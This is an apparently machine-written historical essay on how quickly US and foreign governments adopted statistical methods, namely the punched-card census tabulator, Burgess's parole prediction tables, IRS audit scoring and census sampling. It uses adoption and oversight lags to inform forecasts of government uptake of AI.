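# How Statistical Methods Entered Government, How Fast, and What That Suggests for AI

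## The four cases and how to date a government's adoption of a method

Since the late nineteenth century, public agencies have used statistical methods from inventors, university researchers and private firms to count populations, decide which prisoners to release, choose tax returns for audit and grant credit. Some methods became routine within a few years, while others took most of a lifetime. Forecasters now use this history to estimate how quickly governments will adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and how long legislators, courts and auditors will take to begin supervising it.

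Governments adopted these methods at very different speeds. In 1888 the US Census Office held a contest for a faster way to process census returns, with the contract for the 1890 census as the prize, according to the Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*. Two years later the winner's punched-card machines were tabulating returns from the whole country. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a method for predicting which prisoners would break the terms of parole, the supervised release before a sentence ends. Until the mid-1970s, nearly half a century later, only two US states had such tools for parole, according to Sapir's *Against Prevention?* (2008).

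### What each office had to decide

A census office has to count people by age, sex, race and other traits, and finish before the next census begins. Clerks in the United States did this by hand until the population grew too large for them to keep up. In 1872 Charles Seaton, later the office's chief clerk, built a device that brought several tally sheets close together so clerks could count faster. Counting was still too slow, and the final tabulations of the 1880 census came out only in 1887, according to the Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*. Herman Hollerith, a former employee of the office, then replaced the tally sheet with a punched card for each person. His machine pressed metal pins through the holes, and each pin that completed an electric circuit moved a dial forward by one.

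In Illinois in the mid-1920s, a supervisor and three assistants decided which prisoners to release early on parole, from a prison population of more than seven thousand. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt 2003) describes interviews of two or three minutes and case files so jumbled that a researcher could need a day or more to put one in order. The state enlarged the board in 1927, and its chairman then described a parole decision as the collected judgement of ten men. Burgess offered the board an experience table, which shows the share of past parolees at each score who violated parole. He gave a man one point for each of 21 factors on which his record was more favourable than average. Among men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5 percent had violated parole, compared with 76 percent of men with 2 to 4 points.

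Tax agencies can examine only a small part of what they receive. In 1975 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited 3.16 million individual returns out of 81.3 million filed, or about 4 percent, according to *Audit of Individual Income Tax Returns by the Internal Revenue Service*, a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). IRS staff once chose returns by reading them and picking out the ones that looked wrong. The agency later added a formula, the discriminant function (DIF), to rank returns before staff read them. DIF is a weighted sum of items on the return, and it ranks returns by how much an audit is likely to find. The IRS derived the weights from a random sample of returns, according to GAO's *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*.

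The fourth case is credit. A government that lends money, or insures private lenders against default, has to decide which applicants to accept. Loan officers and underwriters long did this by reading the file and judging the applicant's means and character. A credit scorecard instead assigns points for the applicant's characteristics, and the total ranks applicants by their chance of default. Private lenders used scorecards before public agencies did, so the starting date for this case comes from outside government.

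### Rules that rank people and machines that count them

The parole, tax and credit tools are actuarial methods, which use a fixed rule, based on the outcomes of past cases, to combine recorded facts about a case into a score or probability. The opposite is clinical judgement, in which an official assesses a case without a fixed rule for combining the facts. Harcourt takes similar definitions from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who described the actuarial method as the "mechanical combining of information" and the clinical method as the subjective judgement of experienced people.

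The two differ in how people combine the facts, not in how they collect them. Burgess's list of factors included a personality type assigned by a psychiatrist and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well. Both are a person's impressions, but the method was still actuarial because the score came from simple addition once those impressions were recorded.

Sapir, a public defender in Israel, argues that the distinction between clinical and statistical prediction is weaker than it seems. A psychiatrist who calls a prisoner dangerous because he shows no empathy for his victim relies on a belief about how such prisoners behave as a group, which is a statistical belief even if nobody has computed it. Several widely used instruments also mix the two methods, including the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has a large clinical component. On fairness, Sapir argues that whatever is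 wrong with punishing people for predicted conduct is wrong under either method. The argument is strong, but the distinction is still useful for dating, because a historian can find in the records the year a parole board began to receive scores from a written table, but not a year when officials began to hold opinions about groups.

Hollerith's machine ranked nobody, so it was not an actuarial method. It produced the same kind of totals as clerks, only faster, which made it easy to test. In 1888 each contestant processed the same 1880 returns from four areas of St Louis, and the office only had to time them. According to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, Hollerith took 72.5 hours to transfer the data from paper and 5.5 hours to sort it into categories, a total of 78 hours. His nearest rival took twice as long, with 100.5 hours for the transfer and 55.5 for the sorting, a total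 of 156.

A rule that ranks people cannot be tested in such a contest. Burgess had to study men who had left prison at least two and a half years earlier, because violations take time to appear, and his records could show nothing about the men whom the board had kept inside. He said that a prediction would hold for any considerable number of cases but would not be certain for any single one, so a board member who disagreed with a score could never be proved wrong about a particular prisoner. Parole board members also had to share with the table a decision they regarded as their own, whereas the census machine took over a tedious task from clerks.

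This difference matters for forecasts about AI because governments use AI both to process documents and to score people. The two-year census lag is the wrong kind of precedent for forecasting how quickly governments will adopt AI to score people.

### Which dates to collect

Comparing the cases requires the same four dates for each.

- **Method published or demonstrated.** The year in which somebody showed, in print or in a trial, that the method worked on the kind of data the agency handles.
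- **First routine use.** The year an agency first applies the method to its ordinary workload. Trials and pilot studies do not count.
- **Majority use.** The year in which more than half of the agencies that could use the method do so routinely.
- **First binding oversight.** The year of the first binding rule, court ruling or official audit aimed at the method itself.

The adoption lag is the number of years from when a method is published or demonstrated to its first routine use or to its majority use. Any quoted adoption lag must be labeled with the endpoint used. The oversight lag is the number of years from first routine use to first binding oversight.

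A fifth item, depth of use, is the extent to which a formally adopted tool changes officials' decisions, rather than a date. By 1939 actuaries in the Illinois prisons were preparing a report on each prisoner's likelihood of success on parole, but the board still made the decision, and the existence of the reports does not show how often they changed it. The IRS had a similar arrangement. According to GAO's *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects Individual Income Tax Returns for Audit* (1976), about 70 percent of the returns that IRS district offices audited had come through a two-stage system: a computer scored the returns, and staff then screened the highest-scoring ones by hand to see whether an audit was warranted. Staff could therefore reject returns that the formula had scored highly. An agency can adopt a tool early and still make only shallow use of it for decades.

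The oversight date should also be read strictly, so that only actions that restrict or examine the method count. In 1933 the Illinois legislature passed a law providing for sociologists and actuaries to make predictions for every man considered for parole. The law funded the method without restricting or examining it, so it is evidence of adoption. The GAO's audit of how the IRS selected returns, dated 5 November 1976, counts as oversight because outside auditors reviewed the selection process and reported on whether it protected taxpayers from abuse.

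For parole, the time to adoption depends heavily on which dates are chosen. Illinois began using Burgess's system in 1932 to 1933, about five years after he published it. Majority use came far later. Sapir reports that 28 states had prediction tools in 2004, or 72 percent of the states that still had an active parole system. That implies about 39 such states, so a majority is 20. A straight line from two states in 1975 to 28 in 2004 reaches 20 in about 1995. *An Algorithm Locked Me Up*, an essay from the Prindle Institute, a university ethics centre, reports four states in the 1980s, and a line from four states in 1985 to 28 in 2004 reaches 20 in about 1998.

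The start date is also debatable. The sociologist Karl Schuessler's 1950s history of parole prediction cites Hornell Hart's article "Predicting Parole Success," published in November 1923, five years before Burgess's study.

| Start of the clock | End of the clock | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's study, 1928 | First routine use, Illinois, 1933 | 5 years |
| Hart's article, 1923 | First routine use, Illinois, 1933 | 10 years |
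| Burgess's study, 1928 | Majority of states with active parole, about 1995 to 1998 | 67 to 70 years |
| Burgess's study, 1928 | Majority of all fifty states, about 2002 | 74 years |

All four lags describe the same technique. The number of agencies in the denominator also changed during the period, because many states abolished parole release, including Illinois, the first adopter, in the late 1970s. When a state without prediction tools abolishes parole, the share of the remaining states that use them rises even though no board has changed its practice.

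The lag in the census case also depends on the starting date, though by less. According to the Franklin Institute's *Case Files*, Hollerith applied for his first patent in 1884 and tested his system on mortality data in 1887, which gives a lag of six or three years to the 1890 census. Smithsonian Magazine's *Herman Hollerith's Tabulating Machine* dates the first installation in a federal office to 1888, before the census began. The contest is the better starting point because it was the first trial on census returns watched by the office that would have to buy the machines. For the same reason, Burgess's study is a better starting point than Hart's article, because it used the records of three thousand men paroled from Illinois prisons and the chairman of the Illinois parole board had asked for the research.

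The United States has one census office and one federal tax agency, so in those cases first routine use and majority use fall in the same year. Parole had dozens of separate boards. The census and parole differ much less when both are measured by first routine use, which took two years for the census and five for parole. Most of parole's seventy years passed while the method spread from the first board to the others.

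### Limits of the record

These four methods are on the list because governments adopted them and kept them or their descendants. This distorts any average taken from them, because it leaves out methods that no agency ever adopts and whose adoption lag therefore never ends. In the 1920s and 1930s, Burgess's rivals at Harvard, the married researchers Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, built prediction tables with a different system of weights. But Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, write that versions of Burgess's tool were the only predictive algorithms in criminal justice for several decades. The Gluecks' tables therefore have a publication date but no adoption date in those decades. The two losing entries in the census contest also have no adoption date.

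The omission can also hide fast adoptions. The Census Office used Seaton's device in the year he built it and again for the 1880 census, but the punched card displaced it within two decades, and it seldom appears in accounts of how government took up statistics. These cases help show how long adoption took when it happened, but they provide little evidence about the chance that an agency will adopt a given method at all. A forecast for AI needs a separate estimate of that chance.

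Most of the evidence is also American. Sapir estimates that Israeli criminal justice lags American practice by about two decades, and notes that Israeli laws of 2001 and 2006 require assessments of dangerousness that still include major clinical elements. The two-decade lag is one practitioner's rough estimate for one country and one field. If it is even approximately right, countries that import their methods adopt them later than the American dates, and a tool that is actuarial in one country may be closer to expert opinion when another adopts it.

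Finally, historians and agencies give different years for the same event. Harcourt says the Illinois board began using the tables in 1932 to 1933, while Lejins's *Parole Prediction* (1962) gives 1933. A one-year difference matters little when the lag is seventy years, but it is a fifth of a five-year lag. Citations can cause larger errors. *History of Risk Assessment*, from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, traces such tools to the 1920s but cites a 1936 publication for Burgess's instrument. Using that citation to date the method would place its origin three years after Illinois adopted it.

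The same history calls actuarial tools increasingly common in the 1970s and 1980s, yet the count for the 1980s is four states. Both can be true, because the first statement covers all criminal justice agencies and the count covers only parole decisions. Before using any count of adopters, a forecaster has to check which agencies it includes and which decision the tool served.

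## Census offices and the punched card

In the 1880s the US Census Office compiled its tables with tally marks. A clerk went down the enumerators' sheets, put a mark in a small square for each person with a given trait, and later counted the marks. Clerks had to go through the same sheets again for each new table, and the tables became more detailed over time. According to Hollerith's *An Electric Tabulating System* (1889), the office sorted the population into 14 age groups in 1860 and 25 in 1870. In 1880 so many people had asked for more detail that it tallied each year of age separately, using over a hundred categories.

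Some tables were not just late but never appeared at all. In 1880 the enumerators recorded whether each of fifty million people was single, married, widowed or divorced, but the office never compiled the answers. Senators asked why when they discussed the next census bill, and Hollerith thought the correct reply was probably "lack of funds". Francis Walker, who had run the 1880 census, wrote to him that only time and money decide where a statistician stops. What the office later did with a faster machine was consistent with Walker's remark.

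### From the enumerator's sheet to a printed total

Clerks punched one card of thin manila stock for each person. In *The Electrical Tabulating Machine* (1894), Hollerith explained to statisticians in London that the 1890 cards were divided into 288 imaginary quarter-inch squares, and that a hole in a given square stood for a given fact. A fact with many possible values took two holes. The 1889 design, for example, had ten squares for the tens digit of a person's age and ten for the units digit, so a clerk recorded a 21-year-old by punching 2 in the first set and 1 in the second.

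Clerks cut the holes with two machines. A gang punch made the holes for the enumeration district in five or six cards at once, since everyone in a district shared them. For each person's answers, the clerk used a pantograph, a lever that carried a stylus over a labelled template. Pressing the stylus into a hole in the template punched the matching square of the card. Earlier trials had used hand punches like a train conductor's, which could nearly paralyse the hand after long use, according to Columbia University Computing History's *Hollerith 1890 Census Tabulator and the evolution of the IBM punch card*.

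The finished card went into a press with a hard rubber plate, which had a small cup of mercury under each square. When the operator pulled down the handle, spring-loaded pins met the card. Those that passed through a hole reached the mercury and completed the circuits that drove the forty dials.

Electrical relays let the machine count combinations of facts. To count native white men, the operator wired the circuits for "native", "white" and "male" so that the dial moved only when all three closed together. A sorting box, usually with 24 compartments, stood beside the press, and the same current opened the lid of the compartment where the card belonged. The operator dropped the card in with her right hand while her left put the next one in the press. Sorting the cards into twenty age groups and then counting each group on forty dials gives 800 totals, more than any one set of dials could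 show.

The wiring could also catch mistakes. If a clerk had forgotten to punch whether a foreign-born man over 21 was a citizen, the machine would not count his card. If a carpenter's card was mixed in with the blacksmiths' cards, the machine rejected it. It could not catch a plausible error, such as "citizen" punched for an alien, so accuracy still depended on the clerks who punched the cards. At first the office repeated a share of the punching as a check, and it reduced that share as the clerks became expert.

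### What the contest measured

Hollerith's rivals in the contest were two statisticians, Charles Pidgin and William Hunt. In their systems, clerks copied the data onto coloured slips or cards, according to the Franklin Institute. The Census Bureau gives the hours for all three entries but does not say which rival recorded which time.

| Entry | Capturing the data | Tabulating it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
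| Hollerith | 72.5 hours | 5.5 hours | 78 hours |
| One rival | 100.5 hours | 55.5 hours | 156 hours |
| Other rival | 144.5 hours | 44.5 hours | 189 hours |

Hollerith tabulated the data eight to ten times faster than his rivals. Data capture took him only 28 percent less time than it took the faster rival, because a clerk still had to read every answer and punch it by hand. Punching took 93 percent of his total time.

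The contest also understated what the machine could do for a whole census, because once the cards existed, each further table took little extra time. Hollerith later said that the 1890 cards went through the machines four times. If each tabulation had taken as long as the one in the contest, four would have taken Hollerith 94.5 hours in all, and either rival 322.5 hours.

Sources disagree about how fast the operators worked. The Census Bureau credits an experienced clerk with 80 cards a minute. The Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* puts an average operator at about 7,000 cards a day, which would take less than an hour and a half at 80 a minute. The museum's figure is far more likely to describe a day's work. Clerks at the pantograph prepared about 500 cards a day, which makes the ratio 14 to 1, close to the 13 to 1 given by the contest hours.

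Sources disagree on the date of the contest. The Census Bureau says 1888, but *The Creation and Destruction of the 1890 Federal Census* (Dorman, 2008) and *How the US census kickstarted America's computing industry* (Route Fifty, 2019) say 1889. The later date fits the records better. Congress passed the law for the new census on 1 March 1889, and Robert Porter, the first superintendent, recalled that his office did not exist until noon on 17 April. In an article that month, Hollerith still described his system as a proposal. The adoption lag from contest to first routine use is therefore one or two years.

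By then the machine had done smaller jobs for government. The army's Surgeon General used it to process 40,000 to 50,000 health records a year. The census was more than a thousand times larger.

### Time and money saved in 1890

Accounts of the time saved range from a month and a half to three years, according to WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024). Much of the disagreement arises because the accounts compare different jobs.

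Two years is not a believable estimate for doing the simple head count by hand, though the most dramatic claims about the machines concern this count, which the office finished on 12 December 1890. The Franklin Institute says the machines cut some 20 months from it, and Salem Press, a reference publisher, says they did in three months what would have taken over two years by hand. The count did not need punched cards. An operator read the size of each family from its schedule and struck a key for that size. Dorman reports that within a few weeks operators went from counting 10,000 or 15,000 people a day to almost 50,000. At WETA's average of 47,000 a day, one operator would have needed about 1,330 days to count the whole population once. If a clerk with a pencil had managed only a tenth of that speed, the office's 3,000 clerks would have finished in less than a week.

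The full set of tables is a better test. Carroll Wright, who had taken over from Porter, wrote in the Department of the Interior's *Report of the Commissioner of Labor* for 1895 that he expected to finish at least two years earlier than the 1880 census had. The Census Bureau's history puts the gain in publication at 18 months. But Dorman dates the end of the work to 1897, seven years after the count, which would leave little or no gain over 1880. The Library of Congress (2002) says the machines did in one year what would have taken nearly ten. That cannot be true of the whole census, because five years after the count Wright had distributed only nine of 25 planned volumes and was answering complaints about the delay.

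Wright attributed little of the delay to counting. The machine had removed that bottleneck, and work then piled up at the checking stage. His staff were checking the occupations of more than 22 million workers, broken down by sex, age, birthplace, literacy and other traits, and they went back to the original return at every doubtful point. Smallpox and an office move added about six weeks, and proofreading and printing followed.

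The public got early results much sooner. By December 1891 the office had published ten times as much as it had at the same point a decade earlier, according to WETA. But the complete reports arrived perhaps two years sooner at best.

The claims that the 1890 census saved money are weaker. The Census Bureau's history says the count finished "far under budget", and WETA says the cost of processing fell by $5 million. But the totals in the Bureau's *Measuring America* show that the cost of the whole census doubled.

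| Census | Population | Total cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 50.2 million | $5.79 million | 11.5 cents |
| 1890 | 63.0 million | $11.55 million | 18.3 cents |
| 1900 | 76.3 million | $11.85 million | 15.5 cents |
| 1910 | 92.0 million | $15.97 million | 17.4 cents |

Population growth accounts for only about a quarter of the increase between 1880 and 1890. The budget claim is also wrong, at least against the $6.4 million limit Congress set at the start, which excluded printing and engraving. By June 1895 Wright had spent roughly $8.6 million, a third over the limit, not counting printing and a separate inquiry into farms, homes and mortgages.

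Salem Press describes the $5 million saving from punched-card machines as an estimate of labour costs avoided. But the whole Washington office cost $2.39 million in 1880, and Hollerith calculated that the same methods would cost $3.1 million for the larger population of 1890. A saving of $5 million is therefore possible only if clerks would otherwise have compiled all the extra detail of the 1890 census by hand, but in 1880 the office had dropped tables rather than pay for that kind of work.

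Most of the saving went into more statistics. Americans learned for the first time what share of them were married. For some occupations the office tabulated ten items in one run, so it could report how many people in a trade had been born in England to English-born mothers. Other costs rose for reasons unrelated to the machines. Dorman notes that the 1890 census asked more questions than any before it, and that party politicians treated enumerators' jobs as rewards. The number of enumerators grew nearly twice as fast as the population, from 31,382 (the figure in the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census Historical Facts*) to 46,804.

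The machines may also have contributed to the loss of the 1890 census records. The office made no copies of the schedules. Dorman traces this mainly to thrift but suggests that faith in the new cards made the choice easier. Porter told statisticians that once clerks had punched the cards correctly, the schedules could be put away for good. But the cards carried no names, so when fire reached the only set of schedules in January 1921, it destroyed nearly every individual record of that census.

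### One supplier, then in-house machines, then UNIVAC

The office rented its machines in 1890 because it would have no use for them during most of the decade. Hollerith charged $3 a day for each machine and accepted a penalty of $10 for each day one was out of order, which the office never had to enforce. These were excellent terms for a temporary agency, since it paid little in advance and the inventor carried the risk of failure.

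The arrangement also left Hollerith owning every machine and the patents. He founded the Tabulating Machine Company in 1896, and for the 1900 census he raised his rents to what the Census Bureau calls an "intolerably high level". The office paid because it had to finish the count and had no other supplier.

Congress made the Census Bureau permanent in 1902, which allowed it to employ engineers between censuses. Simon North, who became director in 1903, returned most of Hollerith's machines and tried tabulators designed by Charles Pidgin, who had lost the original contest. Pidgin's tabulators were too slow. North then obtained $40,000 from Congress to develop machines inside the bureau, and in 1907 he hired James Powers, a Russian-born mechanic. By then Hollerith's main patent, granted in January 1889, had expired after its 17-year term.

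Powers and his colleagues built equipment with an automatic feeder and card sorter. A text from the Powers company in SMECC's *Powers Accounting and Tabulating Machines* says the bureau used 300 of his punching machines for the 1910 census. But Powers himself held the patent on the machine he had designed as a government employee. In 1911 he left to found his own company, which soon became the main competitor of Hollerith, the bureau's former supplier.

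The switch took seven years, from North's arrival to the 1910 count, while the original adoption took one or two. The cost table shows no clear saving from the switch. The cost per person was lower in 1900, when the bureau paid Hollerith's higher rents, than in 1910, when it had its own machines. But tabulation was only part of a census budget, so the totals cannot show what the bureau saved on machinery.

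Improved punched-card machines served the bureau until the 1950s. In the late 1940s it commissioned a computer from J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had built ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946. The bureau installed the machine, UNIVAC I, in 1951 and first used it on returns from the 1950 census. Electronic computers thus went from ENIAC's unveiling to routine use in the census in about five years. UNIVAC tabulated 4,000 items a minute, only twice as many as the electromechanical machines it began to replace.

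A larger change in the clerks' work came with the 1960 census. The bureau and the National Bureau of Standards had developed FOSDIC, a device that read blackened dots on photographed questionnaires and recorded the answers directly on magnetic tape. This sped up data capture, which had taken 93 percent of Hollerith's time in the contest. Fast capture came about seventy years after fast counting. Later purchases did not always succeed, and the bureau abandoned most of its plan to use handheld computers for the 2010 census.

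### Adoption by other countries

Foreign census offices could watch the machines succeed in Washington before they paid for any. They still adopted them at quite different dates.

| Country | First census tabulated on the machines | Years after the US census of 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1890 (processed in 1891) | 0 to 1 |
| Russia | 1897 | 7 |
| Norway | 1900 | 10 |
| Britain | 1911 | 21 |

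Austria had sorted its 1869 and 1880 returns by hand. According to the Czech Statistical Office's *Population Census in Austria-Hungary*, punched-card machines made the work faster and allowed much more detailed tables, but a lack of money still delayed the volumes and forced the office to drop some tables. The American experience was similar. Russia held its first general census in 1897, so it had no older routine to replace.

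The gap between censuses can delay the use of a new machine by years, and an office that holds a census every ten years can easily lose a decade by missing one. Andersen, in *When SSB went electric*, describes how Anders Nicolai Kiær, the first director of Norway's national statistics office, saw the punched-card machine at the Chicago World's Fair in 1893. A test machine arrived in the spring of 1894, and the office bought two more over the following year, after parliament had accepted that they would save labour. But the census they were meant for was not due until December 1900, six years after the trial. For that census, 32 women worked two shifts on 18 punching machines and averaged 104 cards an hour each. At that rate, the country's 2.24 million cards took each of them about 670 hours, or some four months of ordinary working days.

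Britain waited longer, and the discussion after Hollerith's London lecture of 1894 suggests some reasons. Noel Humphreys, of the English census office, wanted to try the machine at the next census, but he saw that it would disrupt how his office divided its work. Experts in occupations did one part and experts in birthplaces another, whereas one puncher had to transfer every fact about a person in a single operation. Humphreys proposed that experts mark the difficult answers with codes before the punching began. This was practical, but the office would have to reorganise its work as well as rent a machine.

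J. A. Baines, who had run the census of India, doubted that he could have found anyone there quick enough to learn the machine, and he expected trouble with the electric current. He also had less need of a machine that saved labour, because labour in India was cheap. Many educated men there wanted clerical work and belonged to castes that barred them from manual jobs, so he could fill his office at very short notice. By his account, the cost per head was lower than in almost any other country.

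### The same offices and sampling

Kiær was also the main advocate of another way to get more statistics from a limited budget. In 1895, at a meeting of the International Statistical Institute in Bern, he proposed that governments survey a part of the population chosen to resemble the whole, which he called a representative count. The American office could have used this method to produce the marriage figures missing from its 1880 census, since tallying one return in twenty would have taken a twentieth of the labour.

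Leading statisticians objected. Georg von Mayr of Munich argued that calculation should never replace observation where observation is possible. Kiær also had no way to work out how far his results might be wrong, because he picked districts and households so that their known features matched the census. The institute endorsed a form of the method in 1903, on condition that users describe exactly how they had made their selection, but official statisticians took little notice for the next two decades.

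Sampling still lacked random selection. If chance alone decides who enters a sample, statisticians can calculate the likely error from the sample itself. For a share p estimated from n people, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Suppose a one-in-twenty sample of a county of 20,000 people finds that 10 percent were born abroad. The sample has 1,000 people, so the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, and the true share very probably lies between 8 and 12 percent. For a country of 130 million, a one-in-twenty sample with the same result has a standard error of about a hundredth of a percentage point. Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician working in London, set out the general theory in 1934 and showed why random selection was safer than Kiær's method.

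An American test followed in 1937, when the federal government asked unemployed people to register by post. Enumerators then visited every household on a random selection of postal routes and found that the registration had missed a large share of the unemployed. The sample had done better than the attempt to count everyone. In the 1940 census, the bureau put additional questions only to people whose names fell on two specified lines out of every forty, a 5 percent sample. That was 45 years after Kiær's proposal, whereas he had needed about a year to bring Hollerith's machine from Chicago to Norway for a trial.

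Sampling remained contentious where it affected political power. The US Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" to divide the seats of the House of Representatives among the states. In 1957 Congress allowed the bureau to sample for most purposes but not for apportioning the House, and in 1976 it strengthened the permission and kept the exception. The issue reached the courts because complete counts miss some groups more than others. The 1990 census had a net undercount of about 4 million people, and it missed Black and Hispanic residents at higher rates than white ones. For 2000 the bureau planned to visit only a sample of the households that had not replied, then correct the total with a large separate survey.

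The House of Representatives and residents of several states sued. One Indiana resident had standing because his state would probably lose a seat under the plan. In January 1999, in *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Census Act barred sampling for apportionment. The majority relied on the statute, so it did not have to decide what the Constitution allows. Sampling stayed legal for other purposes, and in 2000 the bureau still sent its long questionnaire to about one household in six. The first binding rule on sampling came 17 years after 1940, and the Supreme Court's ruling came 59 years after 1940.

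Census offices adopted the tabulator faster than sampling largely because it was easier to check. A sceptic could test the tabulator on old returns that clerks had already counted correctly. Checking a sample required the complete count it was meant to replace, and for decades there was no theory to justify relying on a sample without one. The tabulator's total was also still the number of people enumerators had found, whereas a sample gives an estimate with a margin of error, which a state could contest in court if it lost a seat as a result.

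The American office of 1889 was also unusually easy to change. Porter started with a chief clerk and a messenger boy and had 3,000 clerks within little more than a year, so almost nobody on his staff was attached to an old routine. The count had a fixed date, and the machine's inventor, a former employee, knew the work firsthand. Few agencies start from nothing, so the lag of one or two years is a poor guide to how soon an established office will adopt a machine, even one that does its present work faster. The record in Norway and Britain suggests ten to twenty years.

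## Parole boards and prediction tables

When Burgess published his method in 1928, nearly every American state could have used it. According to Harcourt, 46 of the 48 states had laws allowing release on parole by 1925. Yet in 1954 Illinois was still the only state that used prediction tables to select prisoners for parole. The method had worked in Illinois prisons for twenty years, and other parole boards could read about it in criminology journals.

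### What the law left to the board

Under an indeterminate sentence, a judge sends a person to prison for a range of time, and a board later decides when within that range to release him. In most states the legislature set the maximum, and prisoners could apply for parole after serving about a third of it. The reformers who spread this system wanted the length of a sentence to fit the person instead of the crime, so the board could release a man early if he had reformed and hold him until the maximum if he had not.

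The law gave parole boards little guidance on how to decide whom to release. Dawson's *The Decision to Grant or Deny Parole* (1966) found that the decision lay almost entirely within the board's discretion. No statute outside Illinois required a board to consult statistics.

In Illinois the board relied heavily on statements from the trial judge and the prosecutor, which the 1928 researchers often found inaccurate. Its written reasons were short. In one report, the board refused parole to a young burglar who had once been tried for killing his stepfather and acquitted. It had released his partner, who had no record, but thought the young burglar needed "a substantial lesson".

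The Illinois parole system was also in disgrace. In 1926 escaping prisoners killed a deputy warden, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had sold parole for money and political favours, as Stevenson and Cox recount. The governor appointed a group of experts to propose reforms, and Burgess wrote his study for them. The scandal gave Illinois an unusual reason to want a method that politicians could not manipulate.

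A prediction table estimates how likely a prisoner is to violate parole, but it can't settle the other questions before a board. The Illinois chairman told the researchers that his members also asked whether a man had served a reasonable punishment, one that would deter others.

### Scoring a prisoner by Burgess's method

Burgess sorted past parolees into classes on each of his 21 factors and gave a prisoner one point for each factor on which his class had a violation rate below the average for all the men.

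In Burgess's data, 28.4 percent of parolees from Joliet had violated parole. A prisoner there would earn one point for each of 21 factors on which his class had a violation rate below that average. If the staff classed him as a "farm boy", he would earn a point, because 16.7 percent of Joliet's farm boys had violated. If the psychiatrist called him "egocentric", he would earn nothing for that factor, because 38 percent of egocentric men had violated. If his classes were below the average on nine of the other 19 factors, his total would be 10 points.

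| Points | Men in the group | Men who violated parole | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

The board would learn that 34.1 percent of earlier parolees with ten points had violated parole. If the staff had called him a "ne'er-do-well" instead, he would have lost a point, because 63 percent of Joliet's ne'er-do-wells had violated. He would then have had nine points and a violation rate of 43.9 percent, so a clerk's opinion of his way of life would have raised his apparent risk by almost ten percentage points.

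The groups add up to 1,000 men, although Burgess studied 3,000. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, lists the table as covering the Joliet cases. The group rates are consistent with this, since they imply 285 violators, or 28.5 percent, which is almost exactly the Joliet average and well above the 22.1 percent at Pontiac, the state reformatory.

The figures that writers usually quote from this table, 1.5 and 76 percent, are based on very few people. The lowest rate comes from one violator among 68 men. The highest comes from 19 violators among 25 men, which gives a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, so the true rate for such men could plausibly have been anywhere from 59 to 93 percent.

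The scoring was crude in other ways. At Joliet, 24.1 percent of gangsters had violated parole, just below the average, so a gangster earned the same single point as a recent immigrant, whose class had a violation rate of 4 percent. A label's effect on the score also varied by prison. At Menard, in the south of the state, 25.6 percent of ne'er-do-wells had violated parole, slightly below the average there, so the same rule would have given them a point.

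The Gluecks soon objected that factors should carry different weights. Vold tested this on 1,192 Minnesota cases and found that weighted and unweighted scores ranked the men in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Later researchers mostly agreed with Vold, and simple addition remained in use because it was nearly as accurate and any clerk could do it.

### How much the tables improved on a guess

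In 1949 the sociologists Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan proposed judging a parole prediction table by how much it reduces errors compared with knowing only the overall success rate. When most parolees succeed, a board that knows only that rate makes the fewest errors by predicting that everyone will succeed.

At Joliet the blanket prediction is wrong about 285 men. With the table, a board would predict violation for the 110 men with six points or fewer, and it would be right about 76 of them and wrong about 34. It would still miss the other 209 violators, so it would make 243 errors in all, 15 percent fewer. Ohlin and Duncan calculated this reduction for 22 published tables, and Schuessler reports that the average was 16 percent.

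This test is stricter than a board needs. Only four of the 208 men with 14 points or more were violators, so the board could have released a fifth of the prisoners at very little risk, a benefit the index doesn't measure. But for the largest group, the men with seven to nine points, a member learned only that the risk was 44 percent instead of 28, which left plenty of room for the member's own opinion.

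The tables also went out of date. In 1935 Barkev Sanders published a test on 5,683 federal prisoners. Violation rates rose steadily as scores got worse in the first sample, but the pattern became erratic among men released in the following six months. In Illinois, Michael Hakeem checked a table made by the state's actuaries in 1938 against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. The men violated parole less often than predicted at each score, by about 13 percent on average. Ohlin confirmed the drift on some 8,000 cases and found a way to correct for it. The ratio of first-year violations to violations over the full five years was stable, so an actuary could update the table every year without waiting for the final results. This required a permanent staff to collect new cases, and a state that copied the Illinois table without hiring one would soon have had a misleading table.

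In 1934 Ferris Laune, the actuary at Joliet, asked several inmates to guess how fellow prisoners would do on parole. By 1950 the outcomes of 110 men were known. *The Diagnostic Parole Prediction Index* (Wenk, 1979) reports that two of the four guessers had done slightly better than the Burgess score and one had done considerably worse. In 1955 Schuessler concluded that the tables had not greatly reduced the uncertainty about any individual. He blamed the lack of facts that sharply separate future violators from everyone else, not the actuarial method itself.

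### One state for a generation

Illinois kept using its tables because it employed people to maintain them. John Landesco did fieldwork for the 1928 study and later joined the parole board, where he pressed for the 1933 law that put sociologists and actuaries in the prisons. Legislators expected them to do research as well as clerical work. By 1938 the actuaries had scored 9,000 cases on 27 items, and in 1951 Ohlin showed that 12 items predicted as well as Burgess's 21.

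Many of these actuaries were Burgess's students, so the method spread from the University of Chicago to Illinois prisons through personal connections. Schuessler noted that most of the research had stayed in the Chicago area. No comparable group of graduates worked in the prisons of other states.

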